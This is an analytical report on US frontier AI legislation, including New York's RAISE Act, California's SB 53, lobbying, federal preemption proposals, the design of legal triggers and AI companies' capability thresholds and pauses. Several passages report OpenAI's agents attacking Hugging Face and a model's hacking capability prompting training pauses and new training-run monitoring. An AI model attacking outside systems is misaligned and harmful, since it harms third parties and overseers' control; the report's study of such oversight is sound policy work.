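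New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote at the time that the company had given feedback but still had concerns. He thought some key definitions were too broad, 72 hours was too short a deadline for incident reports, and companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, called the bill "unworkable" in a letter to legislators, according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*.

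Andreessen Horowitz opposed the RAISE Act through the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group it backs. Transformer found that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Some of the advertisements warned of harm to start-ups, although the act's main duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. In November the network and NetChoice, another trade group, pressed Governor Hochul to reject the bill (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025)). Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also focused their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

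In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year. In December, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with SB 53, almost word for word (Lapowsky, *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026).

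Hochul's proposal removed provisions that technology companies had fought, but the evidence that the companies caused this is circumstantial. That same week, Leading the Future, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement attacking Bores. An anonymous source told Lapowsky that the group had probably "scared" Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, and Bores himself had recently raised $250,000 for her at a fundraiser. Sources also told Lapowsky that the proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, had asked.

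Legislators won some things back before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists the 72-hour deadline, the requirement that frameworks explain "in detail" how a company handles risks, and a new state office with wider powers than California's. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions:

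| | As passed in June 2025 | After the March 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the heaviest duties | More than $100 million spent on training compute in total | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Whistleblower section | Covered employees and contractors | None |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered | No specific provision |
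| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |

Some amendments made the law broader. The original bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The final law uses California's threshold of more than 50 people. It also covers frontier models that cost less than $100 million to train, which the original definition mostly left out.

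The amendments replaced the compute-spending test with a revenue test, which lightened the duties of labs that train large models before they sell anything. Transformer named Safe Superintelligence as a probable example.

The San Francisco Public Press argues that lobbyists who failed to win a single national standard did almost as well with state laws that are nearly identical in effect. This fairly describes the duties New York now imposes, but it overlooks the new office's power to add reporting requirements.

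### What the companies said later

OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the act's alignment with California's law as a way to reduce differences among state rules. Even Leading the Future accepted the modified version, Newsday (2026) reported, though it kept attacking Bores.

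In September 2026, Lehane listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". This is true of the RAISE Act if he meant the law that Hochul agreed to rewrite. It is misleading about SB 53, which OpenAI welcomed only after Newsom signed it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025.

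Anthropic says it has "advocated for" the same three laws. It did publicly endorse SB 53 before the final vote, but its record on the RAISE Act is more mixed because Clark criticized the bill. The rewrite addressed some of those criticisms by cutting the fines and adopting California's narrower definition of an incident, though it kept the 72-hour deadline.

### The campaign against Bores

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. When Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan, it spent about $8 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary, while groups that favor AI regulation spent $19 million supporting him. Anthropic had given $20 million to one of these groups, Public First. Bores lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had supported the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI agenda (Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy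 war*).

Rogelberg's title simplifies who was paying. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz funded Leading the Future alongside other investors, and neither Rogelberg nor Newsday named OpenAI itself as a donor. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, said it had raised $30 million from other donors before Anthropic contributed. Still, Brockman was helping to pay for attacks on the author of a law that OpenAI later said it had supported.

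The money may have mattered more as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted legislators to know it would target them if they regulated AI without the industry's input. Public First wanted them to know they could count on its support. That interpretation fits the outcome, since voters chose another supporter of the RAISE Act.

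### Trading state rules for a federal standard

In 2026, Congress began discussing a bargain that would combine transparency duties with preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Every frontier developer in the country would have to publish safety information, and states would lose some of their power to regulate those companies. The ten-year moratorium on state regulation that the Senate rejected in 2025 offered no federal rules in return.

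In December 2025, President Trump tried to make progress without Congress by issuing an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 state ones. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so Trump told federal agencies to take steps against them by 11 March. Only the Justice Department met the deadline, by setting up a task force to sue states over their AI laws (Washington Legal Foundation (2026)). In mid-June, Fortune (2026) found no sign that the administration had sued any state or withheld money from one over an AI law.

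On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the terms. Large developers would publish frameworks and undergo audits twice a year. Auditors would judge whether the framework itself was adequate, which Illinois's auditors do not have to do. In return, Congress would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. Both the preemption and the federal duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

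DLA Piper thought the draft could override all three state frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Illinois's would survive. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment. California's confidential summaries of risks from internal use could therefore be overridden, because they concern models that may never leave the company. A report due on the day of release would be harder to classify.

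If the draft became law at the end of 2026, the effect of the three-year limit would depend on whose forecast is right. If Kokotajlo is right, AI research would probably become fully automated while the states were still unable to make rules about development, so regulation would depend on the federal law's strength. If Erdil is right, Congress could probably review three years of audits before that happened.

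The draft quickly drew opposition. NetChoice objected to the audits, while labor leaders and the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected to the preemption. Republican Representative Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter".

In Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI called the draft a productive step. The company favors "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws and Congress then adopts them nationally. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, Congress would require federal testing of the most capable models before release, but the testers could not block a release. If they missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for them. Congress would also preempt state laws on the same risks.

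Anthropic asks for more in exchange for federal preemption. Its June framework (Anthropic, 2026) argues that Congress should preempt state law only if federal rules are at least as strong as the toughest measures the company proposes, which include independent evaluation of developers' risk assessments. Anthropic also thinks governments will ultimately need some way to block or deter dangerous releases. Even with strong federal rules, the framework argues, Congress should override only the state rules that its own law replaces, and courts should resolve doubtful cases in favor of the states. A year earlier, Amodei had been willing to let a national transparency standard supersede state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that AI is accelerating so fast that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient".

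The two companies therefore disagree mainly about what should happen if Congress passes a weak law. Anthropic's plan would usually let states fill gaps in the federal rules on frontier safety, while OpenAI's would not.

### Timelines, commercial interests and a single rulebook

Beliefs about timelines explain some of the companies' behavior. Amodei said Anthropic supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. The Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, writing that it lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". This resembles the usual disagreement between people with short and long timelines. But OpenAI also expects short timelines. In its blueprint, the company reports early signs of recursive self-improvement, which it says may become the most important governance problem of the decade. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about preemption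 even though they share much of this outlook.

A company that already publishes a safety framework has a commercial interest in a law that requires one, because it loses little by complying and gains if competitors have to publish theirs. Anthropic made this point openly when it argued for a level playing field. But Anthropic also said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had similar policies, and none of them registered support for SB 53. Low compliance costs alone therefore cannot explain why Anthropic endorsed the bill and the others did not.

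Andreessen Horowitz had a different interest because it invests in start-ups. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempted nearly all start-ups from their main duties, so the immediate cost cannot explain a campaign of this size. Investors may have feared that the laws would later expand or lead to licensing. Investors in a well-funded laboratory without revenue also stood to gain when New York replaced its compute-spending test with a revenue test.

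The preference for one rulebook fits OpenAI's record best. The company asked Newsom for harmonization, praised SB 53 for allowing it, supported the RAISE Act once New York had agreed to follow California, and warned in July 2026 against "policy creep" in the states. But OpenAI also supported Illinois's law and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, so it was not simply trying to hold every state to California's minimum. Anthropic also prefers a federal standard, but the two companies differ over whether to support state rules that don't yet match, and how much to demand from Congress before giving up state rules.

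### OpenAI's change of position in September 2026

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. Lehane wrote that the company was now endorsing some bills it had not endorsed before "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". If that is the real reason, OpenAI's view of regulation depends on what AI can do, much as Ball's did when o1 changed his mind.

Capabilities had changed, and OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. But OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July, and the Attorney General was investigating. A company in that position has reasons to support regulation even if its forecasts have not changed.

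OpenAI also gave up little by endorsing the four bills, which the legislature had already passed. SB 813 and AB 1405, which do not require frontier developers to hire an auditor, became law on the day OpenAI announced its support. AB 1864 put its main burden on companies that make synthetic DNA. SB 1119 would impose real duties on OpenAI, including audits, but it concerns children's use of chatbots, and OpenAI had already signaled its support. Lehane did not say which bills OpenAI had reconsidered, and he repeated that the company would rather have Congress require independent assessments.

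OpenAI's August request is somewhat better evidence. The company asked California to extend SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the company was asking for duties that are expensive to meet. But it had already begun paying for them, and its competitors had not necessarily done so. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals and could also be necessary.

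Newsom's November recommendations would be a harder test of OpenAI's position, because they include testing requirements set by the state, and OpenAI has argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. If OpenAI supported a bill based on those recommendations while Congress was still undecided, that would be good evidence that the jump in capabilities had changed its position. If it opposed the bill because other states had not adopted the same rules, its preference for a single rulebook would better explain its position.

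## Triggers: the conditions that can switch a legal duty on

OpenAI said it endorsed more bills in September 2026 because AI had suddenly become more capable. With a trigger, legislators can write that kind of reasoning into a statute in advance. Those who disagree about when the public will need a duty can still agree on the event that should bring it into force.

A complete trigger has four parts:

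- a condition that somebody can measure
- a person or body that decides whether the condition holds
- a duty or power that follows
- a way to switch the duty or power off again.

Suppose a law tells a state health department to test whether AI models can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If the department finds that a model can, the developer must check the identity of every user until the department finds that the model's safeguards reliably block such requests. If the law left out the department, the developer would be judging its own model. If the department had no power to lift the requirement, a mistaken finding would bind the developer until the legislature changed the law.

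California has no register of frontier developers, so each company decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. Bommasani and colleagues warn against this arrangement. They cite an earlier New York rule on AI that produced widespread "null compliance", in which a company's silence could mean that it was exempt or that it was ignoring the rule.

A scope rule determines whom a law covers today, while a trigger changes what the law requires after something happens. The same test can be both. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model is a scope rule for a company that passed it before the law took effect, and a trigger for a start-up that will pass it next year. But SB 53 has no stronger state-imposed duty that takes effect if AI becomes more dangerous, so the largest developers will owe the state the same documents as in January 2026, however capable models become.

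A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, whether or not the danger has passed. The draft Great American AI Act had a three-year sunset clause.

Legislators and scholars have used or proposed seven main kinds of condition:

| Condition | Does it track risk? | How could a company avoid it? | When does it give warning? | Does it need a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Train on another model's outputs | Before training | Yes, to choose the number |
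| Revenue or spending | Poorly | Delay selling products | Often late | Somewhat |
| Measured capability | Closely, if the tests are good | Test weakly | Once the model exists | No |
| Harm or incident | Closely, but afterwards | Avoid looking for incidents | Too late for the first victims | No |
| Calendar date | No | Lobby to move the date | On the date, however early or late | Yes, entirely |
| Official finding | As well as the official's evidence does | Withhold evidence or lobby | Depends on staff and political will | No |
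| Cheap automated compliance | Indirectly | Keep the tools off the market | Uncertain | Yes, about which abilities come first |

### Training compute

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", including any model with "high-impact capabilities". Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, after its model passes this threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. Under California's law, a developer cannot make this argument, because compute alone determines whether its general-purpose model is a frontier model.

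Compute gives the earliest warning of any measure because a developer can estimate it before training. This is how SB 53 can cover a company from the start of a training run. Data center owners can also check how much compute is used.

But compute is a weak guide to what a finished model can do. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A rival then trains a smaller model on millions of the large model's answers, a technique called distillation, using only 2 × 10^25 operations. The small model does as well as the large one on tests of hacking ability. The state laws cover the large model but probably not the small one, because they count the compute used for a model's own training and later modifications and do not mention distillation.

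The original RAISE Act, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The rule applied only if the model being distilled had itself passed 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, so a company could have escaped it by distilling the small model again. The March 2026 amendments removed the rule.

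The rival's model would exceed the EU's lower threshold, but it would have fallen below that one too if its training had taken 5 × 10^24 operations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That test is easier to meet than the one for systemic risk, so a distilled model could still avoid the heaviest duties unless the Commission intervened.

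Computation at the time of use causes a similar problem. Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations breaks into a secure network in 10 percent of its attempts. An attacker can run it 50 times and needs only one success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5 percent. The 50 attempts use 50 times as much computing power as one, but none of it counts towards the threshold.

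A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 would take only 6.25 × 10^24 in 2030, which is below even the EU's line. Over the same years, cheaper chips could push many unremarkable models past 10^26, so the threshold would miss dangerous models while catching harmless ones.

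Legislators can deal with this by letting another body update the threshold. The EU's Commission can amend its thresholds. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) describes the weaker role California gave its Department of Technology. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the department must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the Legislature must make any change. The required review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, the definition that left the Hugging Face attack unreported.

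Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter for picking out companies for a closer look. The EU's rebuttable presumption is closer to that advice than the state laws are.

### Revenue and spending

The $500 million revenue test measures a company's ability to handle paperwork, and it reacts slowly. It uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would keep its lighter duties until January 2028. Counting affiliates' revenue at least stops a company from splitting itself up to stay under the threshold.

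Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on general measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, while a revenue test alone could catch a large retailer that was only experimenting with AI. The state laws avoid the second problem because they apply only to companies that train frontier models.

New York's original test, based on spending on training compute, tracked investment in AI more closely than revenue does. It valued compute at average American cloud prices, so a company could not lower its total by using its own cheaper chips. But it counted only each model's final training run, leaving out earlier experiments. As cloud prices fell, a company would also have needed more compute to reach the same dollar total.

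### Measured capability

A capability threshold comes closest to what legislators worry about. The EU's law uses one by classifying a model as having systemic risk if tests show high-impact capabilities, regardless of its training compute. The state laws let developers choose their own thresholds. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of a capability threshold.

Developers learn a model's full abilities only after training it, which is too late for some duties. A legislature that wanted companies to guard a dangerous model against theft during training could not wait for the final test results. It could require tests at intervals during training, but those would cost more and might miss an ability that appeared near the end.

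The tests may also be poor. Bommasani and colleagues ask which evaluations are trustworthy enough to support regulation, and suggest that government testing and industry frameworks could help build agreement. A company that runs its own tests can avoid a trigger by giving the model little time, few tools or unhelpful instructions. A legislature could require outside testing, though qualified testers are scarce.

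### False alarms and misses

A trigger raises a false alarm when it imposes a duty on a harmless model, and it misses when a dangerous model does not set it off. Suppose companies train 40 general-purpose models in a year and five of them are dangerous. These invented figures show what three compute thresholds might catch:

| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | False alarms | Misses |
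|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 10^26 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 10^27 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 prevents both misses but adds 16 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the trigger does. If it requires a published report, a false alarm might do society 1 unit of harm and a miss 50. The total harm is 25 units at the lowest threshold, 109 at the middle one and 201 at the highest, so the lowest is best.

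If the trigger bans release, a false alarm might do 30 units of harm, because people lose a useful model, and a miss might do 100, because a ban would have prevented more harm. The totals become 750, 470 and 430, so the highest threshold is best. A law that combines disclosure with stronger powers should therefore set a low threshold for disclosure and a higher one for the stronger powers.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better measure can reduce both. Suppose the government used 10^25 as a filter and then ran a capability test on the 30 models that passed it. If the test was wrong one time in ten, it would produce an average of 2.5 false alarms and 0.5 misses. The cost of the ban would fall to 125.

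The example assumes everyone agrees that five models are dangerous. Kokotajlo would probably expect more dangerous models than Erdil would, and so expect fewer false alarms from a low threshold. Their forecasts can therefore affect which threshold they choose, even when both accept the trigger.

### Incidents and dates

An incident trigger does not depend on a forecast. State laws use the critical safety incident as this kind of trigger, but its main weakness is that most kinds count only after somebody has been hurt. The original RAISE Act had a wider definition that covered theft of model weights, the failure of critical controls, unauthorized use, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, provided that the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified if that version had been in force.

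The event that starts a reporting deadline also affects how easily a company can delay. In California, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York, according to the State Senate's text of the amended act, the 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A New York developer therefore cannot gain time by postponing its formal conclusion.

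A calendar date, such as the 2028 start of Illinois's audits, is the simplest trigger to apply but depends most on a forecast. Legislators can also postpone a date that arrives too soon for them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawmakers moved faster where the harm was already plain, using the same amendments to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, with effect from 2 December 2026.

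### An official finding

An official can weigh evidence that a single numerical threshold leaves out. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. It considers criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results and reach, including whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. *Recital 111* describes this power as a complement to the thresholds. The power is the EU's best answer to the distillation problem, because the Commission could designate the small model based on its hacking ability.

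The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It appointed 60 independent experts to the panel in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while California publishes no such list for frontier models. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider and lift it, but only with new and detailed reasons.

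On paper, this system allows early warning. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release to the public. A developer that stays silent about a model also risks a larger fine than in California. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

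Finding enough people to do this work is difficult. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. A distilled model could spread widely before a team that small had tested it. Officials may also hesitate to designate a popular model, or may designate a rival country's model for political reasons.

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services switch off the state's incident-reporting duty by finding that a federal rule is equivalent and accepting it instead. If the federal rule later becomes weaker, the office must withdraw its approval. This provision has all four parts of a trigger, including a way to reverse it.

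### The automatability trigger

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, propose that a legal duty take effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, and Frazier, of the Abundance Institute, generally disagree about how much to regulate AI. They present the trigger as a trade in which people who want regulation agree to wait and their opponents credibly commit to accepting it later.

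Their example is an imaginary law against exporting models with certain dangerous abilities. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify the models it covers. The tool would have to:

- wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of models outside the law
- miss no more than 1 percent of models the law covers
- be available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model
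- give a clear summary that a person could review.

The price limit would protect small companies, and no one would have to predict when such a tool would arrive. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that the trigger would also track risk, because AI good enough to automate compliance is probably advanced, and less capable AI is probably less dangerous.

A law that takes effect only once a compliance tool exists may come too late for some dangers. AI models could become able to help somebody make a virus before any tool can reliably recognize which models have that ability. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some risks may emerge before the tools do. Opponents could also delay the law by not building the tool, or by pricing it above the law's limit, for example at $11,000. The proposal's partial remedy is government incentives, such as a promise to buy a compliance tool once someone develops it.

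Even a tool that met the standard could raise many false alarms, because dangerous models are rare. If companies submitted 10,000 models and only ten were dangerous, a tool with 1 percent error rates would flag about 110, of which about 100 would be harmless. People would have to examine each flagged model, so the law would be less automatic than its trigger suggests. The sample clause also has no provision for switching the law off, so it would stay in force even if the tool's price later rose or newer models learned to evade it.

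O'Keefe and Frazier also acknowledge that nothing in their draft would force the Secretary to make the finding, so an administration opposed to regulation could leave the law dormant for years.

### What American law allows

American courts have long accepted statutes with provisions that take effect only after an official finding. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that told the President to suspend duty-free imports of certain goods from countries whose tariffs he found unreasonable. The Court reasoned that Congress had set the policy and the President only determined when the conditions for applying it were met.

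The Constitution limits how far Congress can let officials decide when a legal duty takes effect. Since *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), a statute has had to give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (1935), the Court struck down a provision that let the President ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas, because Congress had not said when he should do so. The test is usually easy to pass, and six justices kept it in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) over three dissents. That decision also let a private company do much of an agency's work because the agency made the final decisions. An evaluator such as METR could therefore probably test models for a federal agency, if the agency itself decided whether the trigger had been met.

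A federal law that let the Secretary of Commerce suspend models found to give novices real help with biological weapons would probably survive a court challenge, but one that let the Secretary suspend any model for any reason would be far more vulnerable. Officials also could not easily read broad powers into a vague trigger, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political significance.

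State constitutions set the limits on what laws like SB 53 can leave to agencies. California's courts expect the Legislature to settle the basic policy and give an agency adequate guidance. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on any. New York's new AI office could face the same objection if it tried to impose safety standards without a new law.

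Courts can do less about an official who fails to act. They can enforce a legal deadline for a decision but rarely dictate the decision itself. Legislators who worry that the Secretary will delay could set such a deadline, or have the duty take effect on a fixed date unless the Secretary finds in writing that the condition has not been met.

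## Capability thresholds in the companies' own frameworks, and what happened when they were reached

AI companies began writing capability thresholds into their own policies in late 2023, about two years before California enacted SB 53. No regulator could enforce these voluntary promises, but they are the best evidence so far of how companies behave when a model approaches a threshold.

Most of the promises were if-then commitments, which take the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place, or stop". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He thought it could appeal both to people who expected a dangerous capability soon, because they would expect real safeguards soon, and to people who expected it late or never, because they would expect companies to do little more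 than run tests.

His main example was a model that could advise someone on building a chemical or biological weapon. The threshold was reached if the model's advice would give a person with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, say more than 10 percent. The developer could then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even keep it.

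Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He wanted regulators to take over once companies had learned which tests and safeguards were practical.

### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a threshold much like Karnofsky's example. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

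Anthropic first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power, or six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. If it was, staff ran a full assessment. They tested a version without safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do, and considered what a realistic attacker could add with better tools and expert prompting. They also forecast how much the results might improve before the next assessment.

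If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision and reported it to the board.

A model over the threshold needed a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic had to make the model robust against persistent attempts at misuse and protect its weights from criminals and most other attackers. It expected the security work alone to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its staff.

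If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those failed, it promised to withdraw the model or, if it could not secure the weights, to delete them. It also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

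The threshold first had an effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic added separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of answers about weapons. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers holding the model's weights. Weights are very large files, so at that speed a thief would need a long time to copy them, and security staff would have a better chance of noticing.

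Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewriting of its policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy of this kind, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He is less sure that this was the best use of so much effort, and he worries that the focus on stolen weights drew attention away from ordinary security.

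Anthropic also loosened the security standard in the same month it began applying it. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. The previous version had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeated the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. This reasoning may be correct, but the change did not need approval from anyone outside the company.

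### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic (2026) said that evidence near a threshold had been too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to achieve the next level of safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had concluded that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

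Karnofsky gives another reason, which matters more for legislators. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Under the old policy, admitting this could have forced the company to pause, perhaps for years. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

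Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain the ASL-3 safeguards, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set nonbinding public goals. For models that can dramatically speed up AI research, it still promises to delay development if it clearly leads its competitors, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. It does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, although a later version adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

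In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits high risk while justifying a release will attract less attention than breaking an explicit promise, which would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and that Anthropic still mostly grades itself.

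They nonetheless came to view the new policy more favorably, because they thought the risk reports and public goals would make Anthropic more transparent and help make up for the dropped promise. Its loss worried them less than it did other critics, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy had also, since 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Many people had missed this clause, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a "binary trigger". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its promise was firmer than it was.

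He also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Less than six months later, OpenAI paused part of its training.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its newest models for two weeks. It also put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve a capability threshold, and to preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework.

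OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for one at the higher "Critical" level. The written threshold therefore helped cause the August pause. But the framework does not prescribe a two-week pause, and OpenAI's leaders, who can reject the recommendations of the internal group that advises them on safeguards, chose the timing and length themselves. Karnofsky could fairly reply that two weeks is not a significant slowdown.

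The pause led to a more precise rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that a new monitoring system must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. As with Anthropic's 2025 threshold, the company must take precautions when it is uncertain. But a mistaken pause might waste hours instead of years, so OpenAI has less reason to avoid triggering one. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

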